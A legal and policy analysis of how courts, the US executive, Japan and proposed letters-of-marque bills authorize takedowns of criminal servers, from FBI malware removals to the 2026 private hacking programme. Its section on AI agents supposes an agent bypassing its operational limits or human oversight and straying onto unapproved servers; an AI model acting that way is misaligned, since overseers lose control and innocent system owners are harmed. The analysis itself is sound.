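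The FBI used this rule in April 2021 against web shells, small scripts that let an intruder send commands to a server through a web page. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had planted them on servers running Microsoft's email software, Exchange. Microsoft publicized the attacks on 2 March, but hundreds of web shells remained on American servers at the end of the month. The FBI told the judge that most owners of those servers were unlikely to remove the web shells, because the scripts were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill.

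FBI staff would use the password for each web shell, the back door the intruders had left, to open it, copy it as evidence and send a command that made the server delete it. They had tested the command on an FBI server, where it removed the web shell without affecting other files, and had briefed an outside expert, according to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021). The operation removed web shells from hundreds of computers. It did not fix the flaws in Exchange or expel intruders who had got further into a network, and the Justice Department warned owners that they might still have to do both.

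The PlugX operation, announced in January 2025, was larger. PlugX is malware that a hacking group working for the Chinese government used to steal files. The French security company Sekoia found the server controlling one version in September 2023, and French police had taken over the infrastructure by July 2024, Courthouse News reported. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself. When an infected machine contacted the server, the FBI and the French police could ask for its internet address and, if the machine was in the United States, send that command.

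An FBI agent swore in the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* that tests had shown no effect on legitimate files and no transmission of their contents. The Justice Department says the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one machine can use many addresses over time.

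French police had done something similar in July 2019 with Retadup, a worm that let criminals run programs on other people's computers. Researchers at the security company Avast found a design flaw that would let whoever held the control server remove the worm. Most of the control infrastructure was in France, so Avast approached the French authorities, who replaced the server with one that made the worm destroy itself. This cleaned about 850,000 machines, according to SC Media's *Authorities free 850,000 machines from grasp of Retadup worm*.

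Canada has since given such a power to an intelligence agency. A Federal Court ruling published in June 2026 allowed the country's spy service to alter, degrade and destroy botnet data on infected servers, routers and household devices in Canada, according to The Hacker News' *Canada's Spy Agency Used First-of-Its-Kind Warrant to Clean Botnet-Infected Devices* (2026).

### What a judge fixes in advance

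| | BadBox injunction | Web shell warrant | PlugX warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Listed domains | Listed file paths on US servers | US machines that contact one control server |
| **Act** | Transfer domains; ask hosts to block and disable | Copy and delete the web shells | Send the self-delete command |
| **Duration** | Until the court changes it or the case ends | 14 days | 14 days each; nine warrants in all |
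| **Notice** | Emails and web publication | Emails and publication, after a delay of up to 30 days | Through internet providers and official websites, after the operation |
| **New targets** | Google must return to court | Not covered | Covered if they contact the server |

The PlugX warrants gave the FBI the most freedom over targets because they defined the machines by a method of finding them. Neither the judge nor the FBI had a complete list beforehand. This was fairly safe because the command travelled through the malware, so a machine without PlugX would not have run it.

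Computer owners had no chance to object to either FBI operation. The rule requires reasonable efforts to give them a copy of the warrant, but a judge can allow a delay if early publicity might help the hackers. For PlugX, the FBI got its first warrant on 28 August 2024 and asked to delay notice until 11 January 2025. Someone whose computer the FBI cleaned in September may not have known for four months, and would then have depended on an internet provider to pass on the notice.

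### Servers beyond the court's reach

An American court can take a .com domain from a gang anywhere in the world, because the company that runs the .com registry is American. It has much less power over a server in another country. The BadBox injunction forbade the operators to continue "anywhere in the world", but a foreign hosting company can ignore it unless a local court or police force steps in. Microsoft brought a copyright claim against Trickbot partly to get around this limit. More countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws, so the company could bring similar claims in more places.

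Governments also have trouble acting abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), police cooperation is usually impossible with adversaries and cumbersome even with allies, and a host country may well refuse to consent to a takedown on its territory. The FBI confined both its operations to machines in the United States. If the hospital in the four-server example were in Ohio, and the gang had infected machines in at least five districts, a judge could let the FBI delete the gang's software from the hospital's server. For a hospital in country C, the FBI would need help from the authorities there.

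Retadup is a harder case because the server the French police controlled was in France, while most of the infected machines were in Latin America, with the largest number in Peru (Paganini, 2019, *French Police remotely disinfected 850,000 PCs from RETADUP bot*). Those machines contacted the server on their own, which makes the operation look less like a break-in. But it still changed what was on them, and French permission could not determine whether that was lawful in Peru.

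### Could an AI agent carry out the order?

The PlugX warrants already come fairly close to allowing this. They let the FBI send commands whenever an infected machine made contact, day or night, and did not require a person to approve each deletion. But every machine received the same tested command. An AI agent may write a new command for each machine it accesses, and a successful test of one command is weak evidence about the next.

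Under federal law, only authorized officers may carry out a warrant, though others may assist an officer who is present and taking part. If courts regarded an AI agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the CFAA in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the officer using it would be carrying out the warrant. No court appears to have decided how closely that officer would have to watch the agent.

A judge who wanted to allow an agent would need to be more specific than the judges in these cases were. The order should contain at least:

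- **Targets:** a fixed list, or a test the agent must apply to each machine, including how it establishes the country and what it does when it can't.
- **Commands:** the exact commands that the FBI has tested. If the agent may adapt them, the FBI should first test the agent itself on copies of the systems it will meet.
- **Limits:** an expiry date, a maximum number of machines, and a ban on copying or changing anything except the malware.
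- **Stopping:** events that halt the operation, such as a file that differs from the tested sample or a server that stops responding.
- **Records:** a named officer in charge, and a full log of commands for the court.

The No-IP case suggests also requiring proof that the system can handle the expected traffic and that someone can quickly reverse its actions. Turning these terms into working limits on software is a separate problem.

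In civil cases, an agent could help mainly by finding domains and assembling evidence. It would then have to wait for a court order. Even the FBI's web shell operation came more than five weeks after Microsoft's public report, and the first PlugX warrant came about eleven months after Sekoia's discovery. Both delays were far longer than an attack with ARTEX takes.

Sezaneh Seymour, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to create a specialized court for takedowns. In CSIS's *Civil Takedowns*, she also suggests requiring less proof at first for quick, reversible measures, such as taking a site down temporarily, than for permanent ones. Under that rule, a company could get an order to suspend the gang's virtual machine sooner than one to erase its contents. The court would still have to ask who else relied on the machine,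 since No-IP's customers lost days of service even though Microsoft could reverse the order.

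## Permission from the executive: the United States programme and Japan's public alternative

Court orders take time and have little force abroad. The executive branch can move faster, and American military and intelligence agencies have long conducted operations on foreign computers without a judge's approval. In August 2026 the Trump administration set up a programme in which private companies carry out such operations for the government. Japan passed a law with a similar aim in 2025 but assigned the operations to its police and armed forces.

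### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

The White House published a national cyber strategy in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the strategy promised to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) concluded that the strategy envisaged companies working with the government and did not give them permission to hack back.

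In March, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, described an even smaller role for companies. According to CyberScoop, he said he was not talking about "companies engaging in a cyber offensive campaign" and wanted companies to keep the government informed about the threats they faced. Five months later, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets companies do much more. By the end of September, Cairncross was defending the programme and saying it would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). His two positions are consistent only if his March remarks ruled out just those operations that companies run on their own account, since the memorandum puts every operation under government control.

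The administration cites the scale of online crime as its reason. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the losses American consumers reported in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. It blames "outdated frameworks" and poor coordination for letting criminal networks thrive, and presents the skill of American companies as an offensive advantage the government should use.

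### How an operation gets approved

Suppose the email company wants the programme to deal with the gang's four servers. To act itself, it would have to become a participating company by passing a vetting process and signing a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect defence and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialize in offensive hacking to be more likely candidates. The email company would probably just give information to one of them.

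**The threat report.** The White House memorandum lets the email company sign a commercial agreement with a participating company and give it threat information collected in the normal course of business, such as logs and the four internet addresses. Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal agencies may also report threats to participating companies. The participating company must disclose all these agreements to the National Coordination Center (NCC), which runs the programme and is part of the government's Homeland Security Task Force. Because the agreements are commercial, a victim can apparently pay a company to propose the victim's attackers as targets. The public text contains no rule for helping victims who can't pay.

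The participating company proposes an operation by submitting an "operations package" to the NCC on a standard template. The memorandum leaves the template's contents to the programme's operating procedures. For the four servers, a useful package would identify each machine, give the evidence that the gang uses it, and specify whether the company wants to copy, disable or erase anything there.

The State, Treasury and Justice Departments, the Pentagon, federal law enforcement and the intelligence agencies then take part in "deconfliction", which means making sure one operation does not spoil another. For example, an intelligence agency might be secretly watching a rented server in country B and would lose its view if a company wiped the machine. The Justice Department also reviews any activity directed at a United States person or affecting the government's obligations under the Constitution,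 federal law or international law. If such an activity needs a court's permission, the government must get it before approving the operation. The Justice Department's review would probably cover the gang's virtual machine in the American cloud, because the physical host belongs to an American provider.

Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every package, coordinate with each other, and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The memorandum does not cover what happens if they disagree. Coordination is a weaker requirement than joint consent, so one director might be able to approve a package over the other's objection unless the procedures prevent it.

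The company acts on the government's behalf and under its supervision. If it discovers that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, it must stop, follow "minimization procedures" and immediately notify the NCC, which informs the Justice Department. In surveillance law, minimization usually means limiting how long the government keeps, and how widely it shares, information about Americans. The memorandum's three examples of going too far all concern Americans or American systems, but they are only examples, so a company that strayed onto a foreign hospital's server without approval would also have to stop.

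The duty to stop begins only when the company discovers the problem, so it offers little protection unless someone is watching closely. Cooper and Chertoff add that it is unclear what the Justice Department would do after such a report, or what remedy an affected American would have.

The two departments may also require a participating company to put up a bond, or money in escrow, of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaches its contract. They could ask a large contractor for far more. But the bond mainly gives the company a reason to obey its contract. Nothing in the memorandum directs the money to the owner of a damaged computer, so a hospital in country C could lose well over $1 million and receive none of the forfeited money.

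### What companies may do, and against whom

The memorandum covers two types of operation. A **cyber surveillance operation** enters systems without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information while remaining undetected. This includes counter-intrusion. A **cyber effects operation** results in the "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction" of systems, networks or the information on them, which includes disruption and deletion.

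Surveillance includes any manipulation or temporary disruption that is essential for getting in, as long as the company does not intend it to cause physical effects or affect the usability of infrastructure. If an agent briefly switched off logging on a rented server to hide its presence, that could still count as surveillance. Because the definition depends on the company's intent, an accidental crash would not necessarily turn the operation into a cyber effects operation.

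The directors may not approve operations that result in **Critical Outcomes**. An action produces one if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to reach the level of a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The directors could not approve shutting down the hospital server if doctors need it for emergency care, but the bar might not apply if the server only handles invoices, so someone would need to find out what it does before the approval. A small risk of death to each of many patients would trigger the bar only if the combined risk made a death likely.

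Cooper and Chertoff point out that the memorandum does not settle whether anyone else may approve an operation above this threshold. Under the reporting rules, a company that comes to believe an approved operation may cause a Critical Outcome must notify the NCC immediately, but this clause, unlike the one on exceeding approved limits, does not expressly require the company to stop. The operating procedures could easily add that requirement.

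The public text also does not exclude hijacked servers. The government must ensure that operations target only qualifying criminal groups, but a group can be the target even when the computer belongs to someone else. The hack-back bill of 2019 would have barred companies from such machines. Under the programme, the directors could approve entry to the hospital's server without the hospital's consent, unless the procedures or the memorandum's classified annex forbid it.

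A foreign group qualifies if it commits cyber-enabled crime against the US government, US persons or US interests. It must also be neither an organ of another state nor "wholly operated" at such a state's direction. Officials must assume that a group meets this second condition unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

This presumption widens the range of targets. The email company does not know whether a government backs the gang, and under the memorandum that uncertainty favours an operation. The word "wholly" widens the range further. A gang that takes some orders from a security service but also steals for itself would qualify as a target even if its official connections were well known. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also reads the definition as broad enough to include criminal groups that receive state support. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may even signal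 an interest in disrupting groups that foreign governments use as proxies.

The presumption is practical because governments that use criminals as proxies do so partly because the connection is hard to prove. Requiring officials to disprove it every time would protect the best-hidden groups. But the presumption is dangerous in a case like Russia, where the line between criminal hackers and the government is difficult to draw, according to *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the presumption were wrong, an American contractor would have attacked part of a foreign state, and that state would not excuse the attack because of Washington's assumption.

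### Whether the CFAA's exception covers contractors

The president can't amend the CFAA by memorandum, so the programme has to fit within the existing law. The memorandum is evidently written to fit section 1030(f), the exception for "lawfully authorized" work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It borrows the section's language, placing the programme within federal law enforcement's "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations". The theory is that a company working under an agency's direction is the agency's instrument, so its acts count as the agency's.

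This argument is reasonable because agencies act through people, and it would be odd if an FBI employee could lawfully type a command but a contractor following the same instructions could not. The memorandum also requires contracts, supervision and written approval, which strengthens the argument by giving companies little room to act for themselves.

But Cooper and Chertoff note that no court has directly decided whether the exception protects private companies. They explain that courts have had little occasion to interpret it because law enforcement agencies usually obtained a court's permission for takedowns or worked with foreign partners acting in their own countries.

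One question is whether every effects operation is "investigative, protective, or intelligence" activity. Copying the gang's records to identify its members is investigative. Disabling a server that is about to attack someone else is arguably protective. Wiping a server to punish the gang or discourage others fits none of the three words very well.

Another question is what makes an activity "lawfully authorized". Section 1030(f) removes a prohibition but does not give any agency the power to break into computers, so the Justice Department and Homeland Security need authority from somewhere else. The memorandum refers only to the government's "lawful authorities". Federal procurement rules also cause some difficulty, because they have long barred agencies from contracting out the direct conduct of criminal investigations. The government would presumably answer that its own officials conduct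 the investigation and the company only assists.

The memorandum's wording creates a third problem. Section 2 lets the directors approve operations conducted "by personnel of their respective departments". Read literally, this covers only government employees, not contractors. The fact sheet supports that reading, since it describes federal law enforcement using the cyber tools and companies helping. However, most of the memorandum supports a broader reading. It sets up the programme "to authorize" companies to conduct operations, and it requires the directors to send written approval to the company. The phrase may only mean that each director handles the operations of one department and its contractors. A one-sentence amendment could settle this. Until then, a defendant's lawyer or a foreign court could argue that the directors had approved something outside their power.

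The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and courts apply it to private parties who search as the government's agents, though not to companies acting alone. Firmer government control strengthens a company's claim to the CFAA exception, but it also makes it clearer that the Fourth Amendment applies.

Whether the company needs a warrant then depends a good deal on where the computer is. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. By that reasoning, a company could probably search the rented servers in country B without a warrant if only foreigners used them. That reasoning does not cover the virtual machine in the United States. The FBI obtained warrants before deleting malware from American computers in its operations against web shells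 and PlugX. Cooper and Chertoff consider it an open question when the programme would need a judge's approval, and expect the answer to depend on the operation and its location.

A company with written approval from the Justice Department is unlikely to face federal charges soon. If a later administration prosecuted, the company could argue that it had relied on officials who told it the act was lawful. But the time limit for most federal crimes is five years, so a company that acted in 2027 could still be charged under the next president. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?* describes the memorandum as purporting to give immunity from federal prosecution, but with significant gaps. One of these is criminal discovery, the duty of prosecutors to share evidence with the defence. If the gang's leader stood trial in an American court, the defence could ask how the contractor got into the servers,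 and the company might have to choose between revealing its methods and weakening the case.

The exception also applies only to the CFAA. It does not affect the hacking laws of countries B and C, and the memorandum does not mention state hacking laws or lawsuits by third parties.

### Automation and AI agents

The memorandum directs the NCC, the government's coordination centre, to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate". It does not mention AI agents. The instruction most naturally covers work such as sorting proposals, checking target lists for duplicates and filling in templates. Reading it as permission for companies to automate the hacking would be a stretch.

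The text doesn't forbid that either. The directors could approve a package that lets an agent choose the steps, and how much the agent decided would then depend on how precisely the package set the limits. An instruction to "disable the gang's servers" would leave the agent to decide which servers those are. A package that listed two addresses in country B and allowed only the commands needed to copy a named folder would leave it much less to decide.

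Using an AI agent also makes the legal theory harder to defend. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypassed its operational limits or human oversight would by definition be acting outside government supervision, and that the company could incur significant liability. The company might also lose the protection of section 1030(f), because the directors would not have authorized what the agent did. An employee who strayed onto the hospital's server would create the same problem, but an agent could reach many more machines before anybody noticed.

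Automation could also weaken the approval. Scale is part of the programme's purpose, and two directors cannot read hundreds of long packages closely. If companies used AI to write the proposals and the NCC used AI to summarize them, the directors might know little about a target beyond the AI-generated text. The memorandum requires them to "review every cyber operations package" but sets no standard of thoroughness.

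### Where the programme stood in December 2026

The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to establish the operating procedures. The memorandum forbids approving any operation that does not comply with these procedures, so no company can lawfully act under the programme until they exist.

*New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Justice Department was still working through the rules for private participation in September. The FBI was also planning more frequent disruption operations of its own and quicker warnings to victims. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 15 October, four days after the deadline, the administration was moving to staff the programme's leadership, while payment and protections for companies remained unresolved.

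By early December the administration appears not to have announced finished procedures or a first operation. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the memorandum does not require the government to publish the procedures, and the classified annex governs the workflow and the rules for choosing targets. The first formal status report is due by 8 February 2027, but it goes to the White House's homeland security adviser and National Cyber Director, and the memorandum does not require a copy for Congress.

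The memorandum does not say whether the government will pay participating companies. Cooper and Chertoff expect future contracts to address compensation because federal law generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services. Protecting companies against lawsuits is also difficult because, according to WilmerHale, agencies generally cannot promise to cover a contractor's losses without limit. Agencies can make an exception for "unusually hazardous" risks, and commonly do so for work such as nuclear activities and weapons, but the rules do not define the term and how it applies to hacking is unclear. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* judged soon after the signing that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". Two months later, several of the details most important to companies were still missing.

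### The Senate's narrower pilot

Congress has been considering a separate programme for the military. At present, contractors may supply the tools for breaking into an adversary's systems, but only uniformed personnel may do the "hands-on-keyboard" hacking, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard?* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Senator Roger Wicker reported on 15 June, would let contractors themselves gain and maintain access to systems.

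The provision sets up a pilot in which contractors would use their own infrastructure under the direction of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. They could not disrupt or destroy anything. Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026) explains that access alone is valuable because getting into a target can take months or years. Operators must then keep that access as the owner installs updates, though they may never be ordered to use it. If contractors did this work, military staff could concentrate on the attacks.

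Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense disagreed about how provocative this would be. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, compared secret access to unlocking a door without permission, which might be a minor trespass. Herbert Lin of Stanford University compared it to North Korea digging a tunnel into South Korea without sending any troops through. A former military cyber commander was more concerned that overseeing the contractors would require significant attention from people, not AI.

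Breaking Defense reported in June that contractors could not conduct effects operations under current US law, and that allowing them to would require action by Congress. In August, the White House approved a programme that includes such operations. If supporters of the Senate pilot are right that even access needs a new statute, an exception in an old one seems somewhat less likely to cover disruption and deletion. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the August programme relies on law enforcement powers and the pilot on military ones. The pilot will become law only if it survives negotiations with the House.

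### Japan's public alternative

Japan started with stricter rules. Its constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and its law against unauthorized access left even the police little room to enter an attacker's server. In May 2025 its parliament passed two linked laws on what the government calls active cyber defence. They require critical infrastructure operators to report incidents, let the government analyse certain communications data for signs of attack, and allow officials to enter and neutralize servers used in attacks. Companies contribute information, but the laws do not authorize them to break into anyone's computer.

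The power to neutralize servers belongs first to specially designated police officers. They may use it when they find a computer that attackers are using, or traffic from one, and urgently need to act because leaving it alone would be likely to cause serious harm to life, health or property. The officers may order the computer's administrator to deal with the threat or deal with it themselves over the network. They may take only measures normally necessary to prevent the harm. If the computer appears to be abroad, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and the agency must consult the foreign minister first.

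The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to work jointly with the police. That option is for particularly sophisticated and organized attacks from abroad on important government or infrastructure systems, where the military has skills or information that the police lack.

Officials need advance approval from a new independent body, the Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with the consent of both houses of the Diet. If there is no time to ask, officials may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission can then review the operation and recommend changes, but it cannot restore a server that the police have already wiped. Attacks by AI agents move quickly, so officials may well use the urgent procedure often, and the commission would then mainly review operations after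 the fact.

| | US programme | Japan's 2025 laws |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Presidential memorandum relying on an existing exception | New statutes |
| **Who operates** | Vetted companies under contract | Police, and the military on the prime minister's order |
| **Who approves** | Directors from the two departments in charge | Independent commission, or notice to it afterwards |
| **Main test for a target** | A foreign criminal group not shown to be state-run | A computer whose continued use threatens serious harm |
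| **Who receives regular reports** | White House officials | The Diet |

The two tests for a target would give different results for the four servers. The American directors would first consider the gang, and could approve copying the stolen messages and decryption keys even after the attack had ended. Japanese police would have to consider the danger each computer still posed. They could probably disable the rented servers if the gang was about to use them against someone else, but would find it harder to justify entering a server only to recover keys for a company whose files were already encrypted. Japan's test also doesn't require officials to decide whether a government is behind the gang before the police can act, although the answer would matter to the foreign minister.

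Japan's arrangement avoids the main legal doubt about the American one, because nobody has to argue that a company counts as a police force. It also separates the people who want an operation from the people who approve it, at least when there is time. But it is limited by the skill and number of Japan's police and soldiers, a limit the American programme is meant to overcome. The power to neutralize servers was due to take effect by November 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how often the commission will refuse.

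## Permission by letter of marque: privateering and the bills to revive it

Congress could also license private attacks directly. The Constitution gives it the power to "grant Letters of Marque and Reprisal", government commissions that let a private party attack and seize the property of named foreign enemies. The shipowners and captains who held these letters were known as privateers, and they made their money from what they captured. The United States last commissioned privateers in the War of 1812, but two matching bills introduced on 15 July 2026 would let the president issue letters to hackers.

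CNN also called the companies in the August 2026 programme "cyber privateers", but Hardy (2026) points out in *Missed the Marque* that the memorandum never mentions letters of marque or prizes and offers companies no apparent financial incentive. Under the bills, however, hackers could earn money from what they seize. Privateers did too, and the law of the time required a court to rule on a capture before they were paid.

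### How the old system worked

Governments issued letters of marque in peace as well as war. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) explains that a British merchant robbed by a French ship could get a letter in peacetime and attack any French ship until he had taken goods equal in value to his loss. Wartime letters had no such limit. Henry III of England offered the first in 1243, in return for half the profits. In the American Revolution, about 700 licensed privateers fought alongside about 100 navy ships, according to the Cato Institute.

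When the U.S. Congress declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812, it authorized President James Madison to issue letters against the ships and goods of the British government and its subjects. Eight days later it set out the rules in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*. A privateer's career under that act went roughly as follows:

1. **Application.** The applicant described the ship, its armament and its intended crew in writing, and named every owner.
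2. **Bond.** The owners and the commander gave a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a crew of more than 150, with at least two guarantors who had no stake in the ship. They promised that the crew would obey American law, treaties and the president's instructions, and that they would pay for any damage done in breach of them.
3. **Capture.** The crew had to bring a captured ship into an American or friendly port before unloading or selling anything.
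4. **Judgment.** A court decided whether the capture was a lawful prize. If it was, a federal marshal sold it at public auction within 60 days, under a further act of January 1813.
5. **Payment.** Two percent of the net proceeds went to a fund for wounded privateersmen and for the widows and orphans of the dead. The owners and crew divided the rest by agreement, or half and half if they had none.

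The commander also kept a journal of each voyage, swore to its truth and handed it to customs officers on reaching an American port. The ship could not sail again until the officers had received the journal and certified that the ship's crew and guns matched its commission. The president could cancel any letter at will.

If a capture lacked just cause, the court could order the captors to return the property. If they had also lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think the ship was a lawful target, the court could make the owners and commander pay damages. Captors could be paid only through this process, so they had a financial reason to bring their evidence to a judge. The court also gave foreign shipowners a place to object. Steigelman argues in *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law* that the usual history of international law neglects these courts, whose rulings on single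 ships affected relations between states.

### Two raids on neutral ships

The courts could not undo everything that privateers did. In November 1814 a boarding party from the American privateer *Scourge* stopped the *Amiable Nancy*, a neutral Haitian schooner carrying corn. Samuel Lathrop, the privateer's captain of marines, reported within ten minutes that the schooner's papers were in order. The lieutenant in charge let his men plunder the schooner for two hours anyway. They took money, clothes and the ship's papers, and knocked down the supercargo, the merchant's representative on board. A British warship then seized the schooner at Antigua because it had no papers, and the supercargo paid $1,000 and court costs to free it.

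The victims claimed $15,000 from the owners of the *Scourge*. A circuit court awarded $2,879.64, and in *The Amiable Nancy* (1818) the Supreme Court added $774.21 plus interest. Justice Joseph Story called the raid a "gross and wanton outrage", but because the owners had neither ordered it nor taken part, he held that they owed compensation for the actual losses and injuries but no punitive damages. The Court also refused to award the profits the voyage might have earned, or the $1,000, which it thought the supercargo had no good reason to pay. Part of Story's reasoning was that the government had chosen to use privateers knowing that some would misbehave, and that courts should not defeat that choice by punishing innocent owners.

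The victims did worse in *Dias et al. v. The Revenge*, which a federal circuit court in Pennsylvania decided in 1814. The crew of the privateer *Revenge*, flying English colours, had robbed a Portuguese brig and a Spanish ship, taking 24,800 silver dollars and about 400 pounds of bullion from the Spanish ship. The court said that acting under the president's instructions did not excuse a privateer's owners from liability for a wrongful capture. Because the owners chose the captain, they were liable for his mistakes and even his wilful misconduct in making captures.

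But the *Revenge* had not made a capture in the legal sense, because its crew sent neither ship to port for judgment and divided the Spanish silver among themselves. The court considered this piracy, outside the job the owners had given them, and upheld the dismissal of the claims. At most, such owners could lose their bond and their ship. A jury had already acquitted the accused men, so the victims had little hope of getting their money back from anyone. Oddly, under this rule an owner could owe more for a captain's honest mistake than for outright robbery.

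### Why governments gave it up

States had trouble controlling privateers from early on. Egloff cites Sir Walter Raleigh, who kept looting after England made peace with Spain, until James I had him executed. When wars ended, some privateers joined the navy and others became pirates. In 1758 Britain encouraged privateers to attack neutral ships carrying French colonial goods, and so many people took this up that the insurer Lloyd's complained. The government responded by setting a minimum size for privateering vessels, which made privateering more expensive to start.

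However, governments put up with these problems for six centuries. Britain pressed for abolition only once it had more to lose than to gain from privateering. By the 1850s it had an enormous merchant fleet to protect, and privateering had become a way for countries with weak navies to hurt those with strong ones. Britain was especially worried about the United States, which could turn its many merchant ships into raiders. During the Crimean War, the United States asked European countries to guarantee neutral trade by treaty, and Britain wanted an end to privateering in return. The Paris Declaration of 1856 guaranteed neutral trade and stated that privateering "is, and remains, abolished".

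*The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, a free-market account, instead attributes the American decline to the federal government, which it says made privateers' performance hard to monitor. That might help explain why Americans lost interest, but Britain's trade better explains the timing of the European ban.

The United States refused to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which banned privateering. The naval historian Michael Crawford explains that the US government would renounce the practice only if all countries also stopped their navies from seizing private property at sea. Otherwise, it argued, a country with a small navy would give up its main weapon while Britain kept its powerful fleet. Secretary of State William Marcy added that greed was not unique to privateers, because regular navies also paid their crews prize money. Many Americans still disliked privateering. Benjamin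 Franklin, who had commissioned three privateers himself, wrote that it encouraged war, cost most investors their money and left behind men who turned to robbery when peace came.

Congress abolished prize money for the navy in 1899. In 1961 the United States joined a convention on the high seas that defines a warship as a ship with a commissioned officer and a crew under naval discipline. Crawford regards this as implicitly giving up privateering. The Center for Maritime Strategy, in *The Case Against Letters of Marque*, says that the ban on privateering is now customary international law, which binds states through their general practice, and that the United States has obeyed it in every war since 1856. Others argue that privateering remains legal for a country that kept the power in its constitution and never signed the declaration.

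All these rules concern ships. The text of the Paris Declaration probably doesn't forbid a state from commissioning a private party to enter a server, so whether a state may do this depends on the general law on what one state may do to another's computers.

### How far the comparison with hacking holds

Egloff uses privateering mainly to understand how governments work with criminals and companies. In a later chapter with the same title, Egloff (2017) compares commissioned ships with the hackers and criminal groups that several states have recently used or tolerated against their rivals. The comparison works well as a description.

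Egloff does not think the similarity justifies reviving privateering. In an article quoted by Oxford's Cyber Studies Programme, he warns that American cyber privateering would risk needless escalation, invite reprisals and set an international norm that is strategically bad for the United States. Because its economy depends so heavily on computers, the country is now closer to Britain's position in 1856 than to its own as a young republic with a small navy.

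*A Case for Cyber Privateering*, an article published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, replies that the United States could set up systems to limit collateral damage and prevent escalation. Such a system has a precedent in the 1812 act. Whether one would work for computers depends on which parts of the old system still make sense there, and only some do.

A privateer could take a ship on the high seas, which belong to no country, but every server is in some country's territory. Identifying a target is also harder online. Lathrop needed ten minutes and a set of papers to establish that the *Amiable Nancy* was neutral. Ships flew false flags, as the *Revenge* did, but a boarding party could search the hold and question the crew. An agent that has traced an attack to four internet addresses has much less evidence.

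The comparison works best for cryptocurrency. Anyone with the secret key to the gang's coins can move them to another wallet. Unlike copying data, this deprives the gang of them. A court could hold the coins while it decided who owned them, much as courts once held captured ships.

So a system based on loot would also reward only some useful work. A company could take a share of the money it seized from a gang's wallet, but it would earn nothing for disabling the gang's control servers. Congress faced the same problem in 1812, because privateers had little reason to fight warships. It offered them $20 for each person aboard any armed enemy ship they destroyed, provided that the ship was at least as strong as their own.

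### The 2026 bill beside the act of 1812

Republican Senator Mike Lee introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* (S. 5000), and Republican Representative Tim Burchett introduced the House version (H.R. 9697). The bills would let the president commission private people and companies to "disrupt, degrade, seize, and repatriate" the property or infrastructure of a "designated cyberthreat" outside the United States. Those commissioned could use malware and other offensive tools as far as necessary, so all three kinds of offensive countermeasure would be available to them.

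| | Act of June 1812 | Senate bill of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who names the enemy** | Congress, by declaring war | The president, in a public registry |
| **Bond** | $5,000 or $10,000, with two outside guarantors | Whatever the president thinks sufficient |
| **Record** | Sworn journal, handed to customs officers | Log, kept for at least five years |
| **Deduction from captures** | 2 percent, for the wounded and bereaved | Up to 15 percent, for bounties |
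| **Review of each seizure** | Prize court, before payment | None |
| **Wrongful seizure** | Owners can owe damages | No lawsuits over acts the letter "expressly authorized" |

The bill would settle one doubt about the August programme, because companies could rely on an act of Congress instead of an untested exception in the CFAA. But its immunity clause covers only lawsuits and doesn't mention criminal charges, so a company would have to argue that its commission implicitly overrides the CFAA. That argument would probably succeed for acts the letter of marque authorizes, though one sentence in the bill granting criminal immunity could have made it unnecessary.

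The bill limits targets to a registry of foreign people, groups or entities that the president identifies as carrying out or sponsoring cyberattacks on Americans or their assets. Publishing the registry would let outsiders see whom the president had chosen and let anyone listed by mistake find out, but listed gangs would also know to move their money. A ransomware gang can also escape a listing by changing its name. The bill sets no standard of proof for a listing and provides no way to challenge one.

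The registry lists enemies but not the computers they use. The gang's virtual machine in the American cloud would be off limits, because the bill covers only property outside the United States. The hospital server in country C is harder to classify, because the bill's definition of a cyber operation includes attacks on systems "affiliated with" a designated threat. A company could argue that a server under the gang's control is affiliated with the gang, and nothing in the bill protects innocent foreign owners.

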